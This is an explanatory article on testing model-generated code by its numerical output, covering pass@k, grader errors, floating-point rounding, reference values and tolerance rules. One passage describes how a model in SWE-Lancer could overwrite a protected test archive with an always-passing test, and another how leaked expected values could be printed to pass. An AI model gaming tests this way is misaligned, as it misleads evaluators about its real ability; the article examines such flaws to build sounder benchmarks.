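# Testing Generated Code by Its Numerical Output: Expected Values, Tolerances and Numerical Stability

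## How a generated program is graded by running it

Language models write programs from descriptions in ordinary language, and most benchmarks of this skill grade a program by running it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For each task, its makers choose some inputs, record what a correct program should return for each, and count the task as solved if the model's program returns the same values. Whole numbers and words can be compared exactly, but scientific and engineering programs mostly return real numbers, such as voltages, displacements or probabilities. Two correct programs often differ in the last digits of such numbers, so the makers must also choose a tolerance, which is the largest difference they will accept. Correct programs fail if the tolerance is too narrow, and wrong ones pass if it is too wide or the inputs are too easy.

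### From prompt to verdict

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python tasks that set the pattern for grading generated programs by running them. They wrote the tasks by hand because the public code that models are trained on already contains solutions to many published problems.

One of the tasks gives the model a function signature, `solution(lst)`, which fixes the function's name and argument, and a docstring, the description at the top of a Python function. The function must return the sum of the odd elements in even positions of a list of integers. In the docstring's three examples, `[5, 8, 7, 1]` gives 12, `[3, 3, 3, 3, 3]` gives 9 and `[30, 13, 24, 321]` gives 0. Python counts positions from zero, so the first example adds 5 and 7.

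The model writes the body of the function. The harness, the software that runs a generated program and decides whether it passes, joins this body to the signature, calls the function on hidden inputs, and compares each returned number with the expected value. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 such tests per task. A program that counts positions from one returns 1 for `[5, 8, 7, 1]` instead of 12, and fails. In 2021, the largest version of Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved this task in 17 percent of its attempts.

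Running code that nobody has read is a security risk, so the harness uses a sandbox, a closed environment without access to the rest of the machine. Chen and colleagues used a container that emulates the host's resources, behind a firewall that blocks almost all network traffic. The sandbox also has to keep the program away from the tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this failed in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but a model with access to the file system could overwrite the archive's contents without the password. It could score 100 percent without solving any task by inserting a test that always succeeds.

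A time limit stops programs that never finish, but it can also change the score substantially. Chen and colleagues allowed 3 seconds on APPS, a set of competition problems. Codex solved 3.70 percent of the interview-level problems with 1,000 attempts at each. The figure would have been 7.94 percent if programs that timed out on some test but gave no wrong answer had counted as correct.

A program normally has to pass every test to count as correct. The APPS paper also reported the percentage of tests passed, because so few programs passed them all, but Chen and colleagues left that measure out. Partial credit is still used in training, where a finer signal helps. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the reward for a program is the fraction of its tests that it passes.

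### pass@1 and pass@k

A language model samples its output at random, so the same prompt can yield a different program each time. The usual score, pass@1, is the probability that one generated program passes all the tests, averaged over the tasks. The more general pass@k is the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes them all.

To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n programs for each task, count the number c that pass, and compute

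pass@k = average over tasks of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible choices of k programs that contain no passing one. Suppose that 3 of 10 programs pass. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3, simply the share that passed. For k = 5 there are 252 ways to choose five programs, of which 21 consist of failures only, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, about 0.92. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83. It treats the measured 0.3 as the true probability, and on average it comes out too low.

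With the 200 programs per task that Chen and colleagues used, the two counts in the formula become enormous, and they warn that computing them directly is numerically unstable. Their script instead computes the same ratio as a product of small factors. In the example, this product is (1 − 5/8) × (1 − 5/9) × (1 − 5/10), which again gives 21/252.

Many later evaluations generate a single program per task. *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4, failed only 2 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. Codex had solved 28.8 percent. Models now have little room for improvement on these tasks, but the protocol is still in use. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on code generation by several cooperating models, takes its main measure from HumanEval.

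### Why running the code replaced comparing the text

Before 2021, researchers mostly scored generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts the short word sequences two texts share. Resemblance is a poor test of correctness because the same function can be written in many ways. For the task above, one programmer might write `sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)`, while another might write a loop that visits every second position and adds up the odd numbers. These versions look quite different but return the same result. Changing the final `1` in the short version to `0` barely alters the text, but makes the function add even numbers instead of odd ones.

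Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for Codex's programs and found that the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily, with wrong programs often scoring higher than correct ones. They also argued that programmers themselves judge code by running tests. Earlier work on translating code between languages and on turning pseudocode into code had already moved to running tests, and pass@k itself dates from 2019. Text measures still have a minor role. *CodeForge-MA* tracks a variant of BLEU during training because it changes more smoothly than a pass-or-fail result, but never uses it to choose between models.

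### The two errors of a test

A program can pass a handful of tests and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from another HumanEval task, which is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that keeps no order. The elements happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's inputs, so the program passed, but it failed when both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

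The opposite error happens when a test requires something the task never stated. Sharifloo and colleagues found this in BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of tasks that use external Python libraries. Some tests required particular column names in an output file, although the prompt had not specified them, so a sensible program that used other names failed. If the task did specify a format and the program ignored it, Zhu and colleagues count the rejection as a true failure.

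| | Program passes the tests | Program fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Program is correct** | right verdict | false rejection |
| **Program is wrong** | false acceptance | right verdict |

Each error has a rate. Write a for the share of wrong programs that pass and r for the share of correct programs that fail. If a fraction p of a model's programs is correct, the benchmark reports not p but

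reported score = a + (1 − a − r) × p,

which follows from the error model that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, use in their survey of 58 studies of automatic graders. Take a = 15 percent and r = 5 percent. A model whose programs are correct 60 percent of the time scores 63. That looks accurate, but only because the errors nearly cancel; about one in ten of the programs that passed is wrong. A model that is correct 90 percent of the time scores 87, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 24.

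The two models keep their order in this example because the same error rates apply to both, which real benchmarks do not guarantee. In the study by Sharifloo and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B had the most failures of the six models on HumanEval and the fewest on BigCodeBench-Hard. It often succeeded on the latter by taking the prompts literally, while stronger models added generally reasonable assumptions that the tests did not allow for.

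These errors matter more when developers train a model on the verdicts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model generates a group of programs for one task, the harness gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training step makes programs with above-average rewards more likely. If the only program that passes in a group of eight is wrong, the step reinforces its bug. If the harness instead rejects the only correct program along with the other seven, all eight rewards are 0, so no program is above average and the task provides no training signal.

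False acceptance also did more harm than false rejection in experiments with deliberately falsified verdicts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems under such noise. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 with clean verdicts. When noise cut the factor (1 − a − r) to 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most errors were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances. The difference is modest, and the noise was random, whereas a real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

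Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors of this persistent kind. He trained a small model twice on 250 short Python tasks, first with the original three or so tests per task and then with about a hundred others. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points, but the two versions' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.20 points. Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger suite would have rejected and found that only about half were wrong, so the stricter tests had errors too.

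The harm to the model was small here, but it can be large. In an experiment on arithmetic tasks, Gupta and Joshi planted a fault that made the checker reward wrong answers containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell from 85.6 percent to 0.6 percent. One likely reason for the difference is that the planted trick worked on every task, while weak tests let through a different bug on each, which leaves a model little to generalise. Zhang's models were also small and trained for only 400 steps, which may have limited the harm.

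### How computers hold real numbers

HumanEval's list task returns an integer, and Python computes integer sums exactly. Real numbers are different. A computer stores most of them in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation:

x = ± M × 2^(e − p + 1).

The whole number M is the significand, which holds the digits in at most p bits, and the exponent e sets the scale. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring double-precision numbers are about 2.2e-16 (2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶) apart. This gap doubles at each power of two, so the spacing relative to the size of the numbers stays roughly constant.

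A real number between two adjacent floating-point numbers rounds to the nearer one, or in a tie to the one whose significand is even. The largest relative error from this rounding is the unit roundoff, u = 2^(−p), where p is the number of bits in the significand. This is half of what many programming languages call machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number. Nicholas Higham's *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (2020) explains that a single addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or square root normally returns the exact result rounded once, so its relative error is also at most u.

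Four floating-point formats matter for generated code. The figures are from *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) and *Half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16* (Higham, 2018).

| Format | Bits in significand | Unit roundoff | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 53 | 1.1e-16 | 1.8e308 |
| Single | 24 | 6.0e-8 | 3.4e38 |
| Half (fp16) | 11 | 4.9e-4 | 6.6e4 |
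| bfloat16 | 8 | 3.9e-3 | 3.4e38 |

Python uses double precision by default. Neural networks often run in 16-bit formats, which are faster but much less precise. The bfloat16 format can represent 256 and 258 but not 257.

A result too large for the number format overflows and becomes infinity, as 300 × 300 does in half precision. An intermediate step can also overflow when the final answer would fit. Boldo and colleagues give the example of computing a hypotenuse, √(x² + y²), with x = 1.5 × 2⁵¹¹ and y = 2⁵¹². The answer, 5 × 2⁵¹⁰, fits in double precision, but y² does not, so a program that evaluates the formula directly returns infinity. Operations without a meaningful result, such as 0/0 or the square root of a negative number, return NaN ("not a number"). Almost any later arithmetic with a NaN gives NaN again, and a NaN is not equal to anything, including itself.

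### Why exact equality fails

In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3. Most decimal fractions have no finite binary form, just as 1/3 has no finite decimal one. Python stores 0.1 as a slightly larger number that begins 0.10000000000000000555, as Peters shows in *Floating Point Arithmetic*, a chapter of the official Python tutorial.

The rest is easiest to follow in units of 2⁻⁵⁴, the gap between neighbouring doubles around 0.3. In these units

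- the stored 0.1 is 1801439850948198.5,
- the stored 0.2 is 3602879701896397,
- their exact sum is 5404319552844595.5.

Doubles near 0.3 are whole multiples of 2^-54, and the exact sum of the stored 0.1 and 0.2 lies halfway between two of them. The tie is rounded to the even multiple, whose multiplier ends in 596, but the multiplier for the stored 0.3 ends in 595. Python therefore prints the sum as 0.30000000000000004, and the test `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` is false even though neither the program nor the hardware has a fault.

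The order of operations also affects the result. The expressions (1e16 + 1) − 1e16 and (1e16 − 1e16) + 1 are algebraically equal, but in double precision the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. Neighbouring doubles near 1e16 are 2 apart, so 1e16 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds down to 1e16. The first result is completely wrong even though the relative error of each operation is below u.

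The rounding error is usually small. Adding 0.1 to a running total ten times gives 0.9999999999999999, while Python's `math.fsum`, which tracks the digits each addition loses, gives 1.0. Both are reasonable ways to add ten numbers, so a harness that accepted only 1.0 would wrongly reject the simple loop.

Exact equality is the right test for integers and text. For real-valued output, it would in effect require a program to perform the same operations in the same order as the program that produced the expected value. A correct program that computed the value differently would fail, which is also the problem with grading code by matching its text. The Python documentation's *Floating Point Arithmetic* instead recommends `math.isclose`, which accepts 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 as equal to 0.3 because it allows a small difference, called the tolerance. A harness for numerical code needs both a tolerance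 and an expected value accurate enough to compare against.

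## Where the expected values come from

A person can work out by hand that the odd elements in even positions of `[5, 8, 7, 1]` add up to 12. The stress in a loaded bracket or the energy of a molecule is too hard to calculate this way, so the makers of a numerical benchmark take most expected values from another computation, and any error in that computation becomes an error in the test.

### Reference programs and stored outputs

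The most direct source is a reference program, a trusted implementation that receives the same inputs as the generated one. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, used one to test 27 student programs for a simulated missile-defence system. Their "gold program" had already run several million test cases in an earlier project, and its code was reviewed further after they had it translated into Pascal. SciCode, a benchmark of research code, was prepared less carefully, and some of its expected values are wrong. When a reference program is wrong, correct programs fail and programs that repeat its mistake pass.

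A reference program without bugs can still be inaccurate. Partial differential equations (PDEs) describe quantities that vary over space or time, such as heat or voltage. Programs that solve them usually divide the region into a mesh of small cells and compute an approximation that depends on the mesh. In an example from heart treatment, Dovelos (2026), *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, considers the electrical impedance of an electrode touching the heart muscle. A rigorous calculation puts it at 93.9503 ohms. Dovelos also ran FEniCSx, a widely used solver package, on meshes like those a typical user would build. A standard formula for estimating the mesh error gave a range of 93.57 to 93.95 ohms, which just misses the true value and has its midpoint 0.2 percent below it. A more cautious safety factor widens the range to include the true value. Expected values from such a run would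 be accurate enough for a tolerance of 1 percent, but not for 0.1 percent.

Many developers run a program once, store its output and compare the output of every later version with it. *Testing and benchmarking emerging supercomputers via the MFC flow solver* (Wilfong, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes about 500 such tests for MFC, a program that simulates fluid flow. MFC itself produces the expected values, which are stored in golden files, and a second file records the compiler settings and hardware. In double precision, the default absolute and relative tolerances are both 1e-12, which allows for rounding and for optimised arithmetic that departs slightly from the floating-point standard. The tests have exposed at least 15 bugs in compilers and computer systems, as well as bugs that the developers introduced while reorganising MFC's code.

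Stored output shows whether a program still behaves as it did, which is useful only if the original was correct. If the first version had an error, the golden file preserves it, and the test fails when someone fixes the program. The narrow tolerance also depends on every version performing nearly the same operations. A flow solver that a language model wrote from scratch would use its own mesh and formulas, and its results would differ from MFC's by far more than 1e-12 even if they were correct. Stored output is therefore better suited to generated code that translates or speeds up an existing program.

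### Certified values and extra digits

For some problems, the answer is known to many digits. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened its *Statistical Reference Datasets (StRD)* in 1997. The collection has 58 datasets with certified results for means, standard deviations, regressions and similar statistics. For the linear procedures, NIST carried 500 digits through every step. According to NIST's *Analysis of Variance*, its programs read the data in exactly and rounded only the final results, to 15 digits. Nonlinear regression has no such direct calculation, so NIST offers "best-available" values, confirmed in ordinary double precision with at least two algorithms and software packages.

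An exact expected value can still be the wrong one to test against. Stata, a maker of statistics software, reproduces the description of the NumAcc4 dataset, which contains 1,001 numbers that differ only in the last decimal place. The first is 10000000.2, and the rest alternate between 10000000.1 and 10000000.3. Their standard deviation is exactly 0.1, but double precision cannot represent these decimals exactly. Neighbouring doubles near ten million are about 1.9e-9 apart, and rounding moves the lower values down by 3.7e-10 and the upper ones up by 7.5e-10. The numbers that reach the program therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.10000000056.

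A program that made no further error would return this value, which differs from 0.1 by a relative 5.6e-9. With a relative tolerance of 1e-9, the harness would reject it. No program can recover digits lost in storing the data, as NIST's *Univariate Summary Statistics* points out. Test writers have to decide whether the test concerns the decimal data or the stored numbers, and set the expected value or the tolerance accordingly.

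Rerunning a reference program in higher precision removes almost all rounding error, but it does not correct mistakes in the formula. A program that divides the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1 gives the wrong standard deviation for NumAcc4, 0.09995, even with 500 digits of precision. Higher precision also does not reduce the error from a coarse mesh.

Certified values exist for few inputs. NIST grades its analysis-of-variance datasets by how many leading digits the values share (1, 7 or 13 in the constructed datasets), because more shared digits make the calculation harder. It warns that a program can succeed on a hard dataset but fail on an easier one. The certified values have also been public for decades, so a language model may have seen them in training.

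### A solver that uses another method

Where no certified value exists, a program based on a different method can supply the expected value. In *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code*, Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues (2026) had five language models write programs based on quantum algorithms and checked the results with conventional solvers. In one task, finding the lowest energy of a small magnetic system, the generated program searches with a quantum algorithm, while the conventional solver writes the system as a matrix and computes its eigenvalues. The same coding mistake is unlikely to appear in both programs, so a match is good evidence that both are right.

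The Q-SAGE procedure reports each failure back to the model and allows up to ten attempts in total. Within that limit, the models solved 88 percent of runs on the magnetic system but only 2.8 percent on a harder model of interacting electrons. The strongest model, GPT-5.2, failed in 43 of 800 attempts to compute the energy of a hydrogen molecule. In 39 of those failures, its program ran normally but returned a wrong number, so a harness without expected values would have missed them.

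The computation that the conventional solvers need grows exponentially with the size of the system, so Baresi and colleagues could check only small cases. These cases don't require a quantum computer, and a program that handles them correctly may still fail on larger ones. Many quantum algorithms are also approximate, so a correct program's output can differ from the exact energy, and whether it passes then depends on the tolerance. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that an error in their solvers or tolerances would change their results.

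In half of the runs, the feedback to the model also contained the expected value, so a program could have passed by printing that number. Success rates did not differ significantly between the two halves, which suggests that this was uncommon, but a benchmark is safer if it hides the expected value.

### Choosing the solution first

Most PDEs have no certified answer, so a common check is to refine the mesh and see whether the result converges. Dovelos tested this check by inserting five one-line bugs into a correct solver that Claude Opus 5.5 had written for the electrode problem.

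| Program | Impedance (ohms) |
|---|---|
| True value | 93.95 |
| Correct program | 93.90 |
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 |
| Radius missing from an integral around the axis | 0.393 |
| Factor 2π missing from the current | 590.0 |

All five wrong programs converged as the mesh became finer, just as the correct one did. Refining the mesh compares a program only with itself, so it cannot show that the program is solving the wrong problem. Even with a perfect expected value, a tolerance of 1 percent would accept the insulated boundary, because its error is about 0.2 percent.

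The method of manufactured solutions takes the expected values from a function u that the tester chooses. The tester substitutes u into the equation the program solves and works out which source term would make u the exact solution. The program receives this source term and the matching boundary values, and the tester compares its output with u. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016) explains the method and applies it to a plasma simulation code.

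Take the equation −u″ = f between x = 0 and x = 1, and choose u = 2 sin(πx). Differentiating twice gives f = 2π² sin(πx), and u is zero at both ends. The program places points a distance h apart and replaces the second derivative with

[u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)] / h².

With h = 1/20 its largest error is 4.1e-3, and with h = 1/40 it is 1.03e-3.

These two errors give more information than either does alone. On a fine mesh the error is roughly C × h^p, where C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. Halving h therefore divides the error by 2^p, so

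p = log₂(error at h / error at h/2) = log₂(4.1e-3 / 1.03e-3) ≈ 2.

The theoretical order of this formula is also 2. The BOUT++ paper treats such order tests as the most rigorous check on an implementation, because a mistake can change how fast the error shrinks even when the error itself is small.

A faulty boundary condition is a typical case. Suppose the problem prescribes the slope of u at x = 1, and the program imposes it half a cell too far to the left. With u = eˣ and 1,000 cells, the largest error is 1.36e-3, or 0.05 percent of the value of u there, so the program meets a tolerance of 0.1 percent. With 2,000 cells, the error is 6.8e-4. Halving the cell width only halves the error, so the order of convergence p is 1 instead of 2.

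If the tester uses u = 2 sin(πx) again, the test misses the same fault. Moving the slope condition by half a cell changes the prescribed slope by about (h/2) × u″(1), and u″(1) is zero for this function. The remaining error shrinks like h², so p comes out as 2. This is why *Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) recommends smooth functions whose derivatives are generally not zero. An unlucky choice of u can also make the observed order too high. In *Numerical scheme for solving the nonuniformly forced cubic and quintic Swift-Hohenberg equations* (2020), a second-order program showed an order of about 4 for one manufactured solution because some of its errors cancelled.

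An order near 1 is not always a fault, because some standard methods are only first-order. *PDE-SHARP* (2025), which has language models write and refine PDE solvers, reports that most generated solvers converge at this rate. Using p as a test therefore requires knowing which method the program uses or specifying the order in the task. The meshes must also be in the right range, because a finer mesh no longer helps once the error reaches the limit of machine precision. *OpenSBLI* (2016), which checked automatically generated flow solvers of orders 2 to 12, found an anomaly at order 12, probably for this reason.

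*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 645 PDE tasks for language models, builds many of its tasks from manufactured solutions and keeps the chosen functions hidden. For the others, it takes expected values from finer meshes, higher-order methods and stricter solver settings. It measures accuracy from a single output and allows up to ten times the error of a baseline solver. A program with the half-cell fault could pass by using a very fine mesh, although it must finish within three times the baseline's running time, which limits how fine the mesh can be.

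Manufactured solutions test the solver on a problem the tester chose, not the one in the task. A program that solves its equations correctly but has the conductivities of tissue and blood swapped will pass verification and still give the wrong answer.

Dovelos's own check avoids this because it works on the actual problem and needs no stored answer. Any voltage field with the correct values on the electrode and the ground gives a lower bound on the impedance, and any current that conserves charge gives an upper bound. The bounds tighten as the two fields approach the true ones. A separate checker tests the boundary values of the program's voltage field, computes both bounds while fully accounting for rounding, and checks that the program's impedance lies between them. If the program does not supply the current, an auxiliary routine does.

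The checker caught all five bugs. Two programs had wrong boundary values, and the other three reported an impedance outside the bounds. With the conductivities swapped, for instance, the program returned 136.7 ohms when the bounds were 88.62 and 93.98. The checker also proved that the correct program's answer was accurate to 0.1 percent. These bounds apply only to linear, steady problems of one mathematical class, so other equations would need different bounds.

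### Relations between outputs, and problems with several answers

A tester who does not know the right output may still know how it should change when the input changes. A rule describing this is called a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. It gives the example of squaring a number, where negating the input must leave the output unchanged. Testers can apply one relation to any number of randomly generated inputs.

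The sample standard deviation obeys several such relations. For the values 2, 4 and 6 it is 2. Adding 100 to each value should leave it unchanged, and multiplying each by 3 should triple it. A program that breaks either rule is wrong, and a tester can see this without knowing that the correct answer for the original list is 2. But a program that divides by n instead of n − 1 satisfies both rules, returning 1.63 for the original list, 1.63 after the addition and 4.90 after the multiplication. Listing every value twice exposes the error, because the correct result falls from 2 to 1.79 while the wrong program still returns 1.63.

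These relations need a tolerance too. NumAcc4 is the list 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and so on with ten million added to each value, and storing the larger numbers changes the standard deviation by 5.6e-10. A relation can also be false, and it then rejects correct programs. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that testers often guess their relations, and argues that optimisation is one of the few fields where theory supplies an unlimited number of provable ones. For example, loosening a constraint in a cost-minimisation problem can never raise the minimum cost.

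Some problems have several right answers, and a harness that stores only one will reject the others. In MaxCut, one of the Q-SAGE tasks, the goal is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In a triangle, separating any one node from the other two cuts two of the three links, which is the maximum. Q-SAGE's formulation reduces the problem to a single number, the lowest energy, which corresponds to the best cut.

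If the task asks for a division of a network, the harness can count the links that the returned division cuts and compare the count with the best possible value. It should not rely on a count reported by the program, which could output the best value without having found a division that achieves it. Eigenvectors also have more than one correct answer, since reversing the sign of a correct eigenvector gives another. A harness can check an eigenvector by multiplying it by the matrix and comparing the result with the eigenvector times its eigenvalue, although a small difference does not always mean the eigenvector is accurate.

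### When independently written programs agree

A tester with no better source can run several independently written programs and use the answer they agree on as the expected value. Engineers proposed this for safety-critical software decades ago. As Knight and Leveson describe the argument, two such programs are unlikely to contain the same fault, so a tester can run both on many inputs and assume the output is correct wherever they agree.

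Disagreement between independently written programs can at least reveal faults. Hatton's *The T-Experiments* (1997) compared nine commercial packages that process seismic recordings for the oil industry. Rival companies had written them independently from the same published algorithms, and a 46-page document fixed all the settings. The outputs agreed to about six significant figures after the packages had read the data, but only to about one at the end of the processing. Differences between machines explain little of this, since an earlier study had found that a single package's outputs agreed to four figures across different machines and compilers. Hatton took several discrepancies back to the developers, and each time they found a fault. If a benchmark had used any one of these packages as its reference program, the other eight would probably have failed.

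Agreement between separately written programs is weaker evidence that a value is correct, because the programs can fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson ran their 27 programs, written by students at two universities, on one million random inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). About half of the faults involved more than one program.

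In one shared fault, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but small angles have almost the same cosine. The cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians, for example, agree to five decimal places. All programs used a supplied comparison function that ignored small differences, and in borderline cases it gave the wrong result for the cosines. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of numerical analysis, which independent authors can easily share.

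Programs written by language models share faults too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from coding agents. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three.

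Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

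Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how much disagreement alone can reveal. For each task in HumanEval and in MBPP, another set of short Python problems, they had a model write ten programs and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. If two programs return different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. The probability that two randomly chosen programs disagree therefore cannot exceed twice the probability that one program errs:

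disagreement ≤ 2 × error.

Checking whether the programs disagree requires no reference program, and it detected 69 percent of the MBPP tasks and 66 percent of the HumanEval tasks where some output was wrong, averaged over 16 models. With only two programs per task, it detected 40 and 33 percent for GPT-4o.

The remaining third are tasks where the programs made the same mistake. When all ten programs agreed on every input, their shared output was wrong 19 percent of the time on MBPP and 5 percent on HumanEval. The average error rates over all tasks were 30 and 11 percent, so agreement makes errors less likely but leaves many of them, especially on MBPP. Expected values chosen by agreement would include these errors, and a model that repeated them would be marked correct.

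Valentin and colleagues also assume that each input has exactly one correct output, and they compare outputs for exact equality. This assumption doesn't hold for numerical programs, because the outputs of correct programs can differ in their last digits. If an output is acceptable when it is within a tolerance t of the true value, two acceptable outputs can differ by up to 2t, so only a larger difference proves that at least one of the programs is wrong.

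## How a computed number is compared with the expected one

The comparison rule is the formula that decides whether the program's output, a, counts as equal to the expected value, b. In most harnesses it is a single line of code, often a library call with its default settings.

A small HumanEval task shows how much depends on this line. The function `truncate_number` must return the fractional part of a positive number, which for 123.000001 is 0.000001. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reference program returns 9.999999974752427e-7. The program has no bug. The input has no exact binary form, so storing it shifts it by about 2.5e-15. That shift is negligible relative to 123, but after the program subtracts 123, it becomes a relative error of 2.5e-9 in the result.

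Suppose one generated program works on the decimal digits and correctly returns 0.000001, while another drops small fractions and incorrectly returns 0. Several common comparison rules misjudge one of them.

### Exact equality and rounding

The test `a == b` rejects the correct result 0.000001. Language models make this mistake in the tests they write. Usami and colleagues had two models write programs and tests for them, then examined 28 cases in which a test's stated answer disagreed even with the reference program. Of the 127 checks they could evaluate, 34 disagreed under exact equality, and two of those, both for `truncate_number`, differed only by rounding. The mistake is common enough that Astral's *float-equality-comparison (RUF069)*, a rule in a tool that scans Python code for likely errors, flags every such comparison.

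A tempting repair is to round both numbers first:

round(a, n) == round(b, n),

where n is the number of decimals. This works for `truncate_number` with n = 6, but it can still separate numbers that are almost equal. With n = 3, 0.12349999 rounds to 0.123 and 0.12350001 rounds to 0.124, so the rule rejects a difference of 2e-8. It accepts 0.1235001 against 0.1244999, which are about 50,000 times further apart, because both round to 0.124.

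Rounding both numbers to more decimals only moves the rounding boundaries closer together. If outputs carry an error of 1e-6 and the harness rounds to three decimals, about one value in a thousand rounds differently from its expected value. An array of a thousand such values then fails about 63 percent of the time. Rounding the difference instead of the two numbers avoids the problem, and `assertAlmostEqual` in Python's `unittest` module does this.

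### Absolute and relative difference

The simplest rule with a real tolerance is

|a − b| ≤ atol,

where atol is a fixed amount. Haque, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *FixEval*, a benchmark of repairs to faulty contest programs, accept a numerical output if it differs from the expected one by less than 1e-8. They chose this value because it was the most frequent cutoff among their problems, and they apply it to all of them. A program that prints 1/3 as 0.333333 is off by 3.3e-7 and fails, even if the original contest allowed an error of 1e-6.

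For large numbers, an absolute tolerance of 1e-8 is equivalent to exact equality. Above about 67 million, neighbouring doubles are at least 1.5e-8 apart, so no two different doubles can be within 1e-8 of each other. For small numbers, an absolute tolerance can be far too loose. With atol = 1e-6, the wrong answer 0 passes for `truncate_number(123.000001)` because it is off by slightly less than 1e-6.

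Whether an output passes also depends on the unit. If the expected displacement is 0.0030 metres and the program returns 0.0031, the output passes with an absolute tolerance of 0.01. In millimetres the values are 3.0 and 3.1, and the output fails with the same tolerance.

A relative rule avoids this by scaling the permitted difference with the expected value:

|a − b| ≤ rtol × |b|.

A relative tolerance fails when the expected value is zero, because the permitted difference is then zero too. The sine of π is 0, but Python's `math.sin(math.pi)` returns 1.2e-16, since the stored π is not exactly π. No relative tolerance below 1 makes these two values match. Values that should be zero are common in engineering output, such as the sideways displacement of a beam that a load pushes straight down.

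### Adding the two tolerances

NumPy, Python's standard library for numerical arrays, combines the two rules by adding the tolerances:

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|.

The absolute part handles expected values near zero, and the relative part handles large ones. PyTorch, a library for neural networks, uses the same formula in `torch.allclose`, and KernelBench, a benchmark of generated GPU code, relies on that function.

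In both libraries the defaults are rtol = 1e-5 and atol = 1e-8. The relative and absolute parts of the tolerance are equal when |b| is 0.001, and below that the absolute part is larger. If the expected displacement is 3e-9 metres, an output of 0 is off by only 3e-9, less than the 1e-8 allowed, so a program that always returns 0 passes. NumPy's documentation warns that the default atol is unsuitable for numbers much smaller than one. In one of its examples, 1e-10 and 1e-20 count as close, although one is ten billion times the other.

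The default also applies when a tester sets only the other tolerance. Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *FEM-Bench*, a benchmark of 33 tasks in computational mechanics, print the code of a task about the stiffness of a beam. One of its bundled tests fixes one end of the beam, loads the other and compares the deflection with a textbook formula. The expected deflection is −3.2e-5, and the call is

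`np.isclose(delta_z, delta_expected, rtol=1e-9)`.

Because the call leaves atol at 1e-8, the permitted difference is 1e-8 plus a negligible 3.2e-14. The effective relative tolerance is therefore about 3e-4, roughly 300,000 times wider than it appears from the code.

Another test in the same file omits rtol instead. It checks that the stiffness matrix is symmetric with atol = 1e-12 but leaves rtol at its default of 1e-5. Some mirrored entries are 2.4e12, so they could differ by 24 million and still pass. Neither omission is likely to matter here, because FEM-Bench grades generated functions with a separate comparison, and the known wrong version that these tests must catch, which swaps two bending constants, gets the deflections wrong by a third or more. Still, it is safer to state both tolerances in every call.

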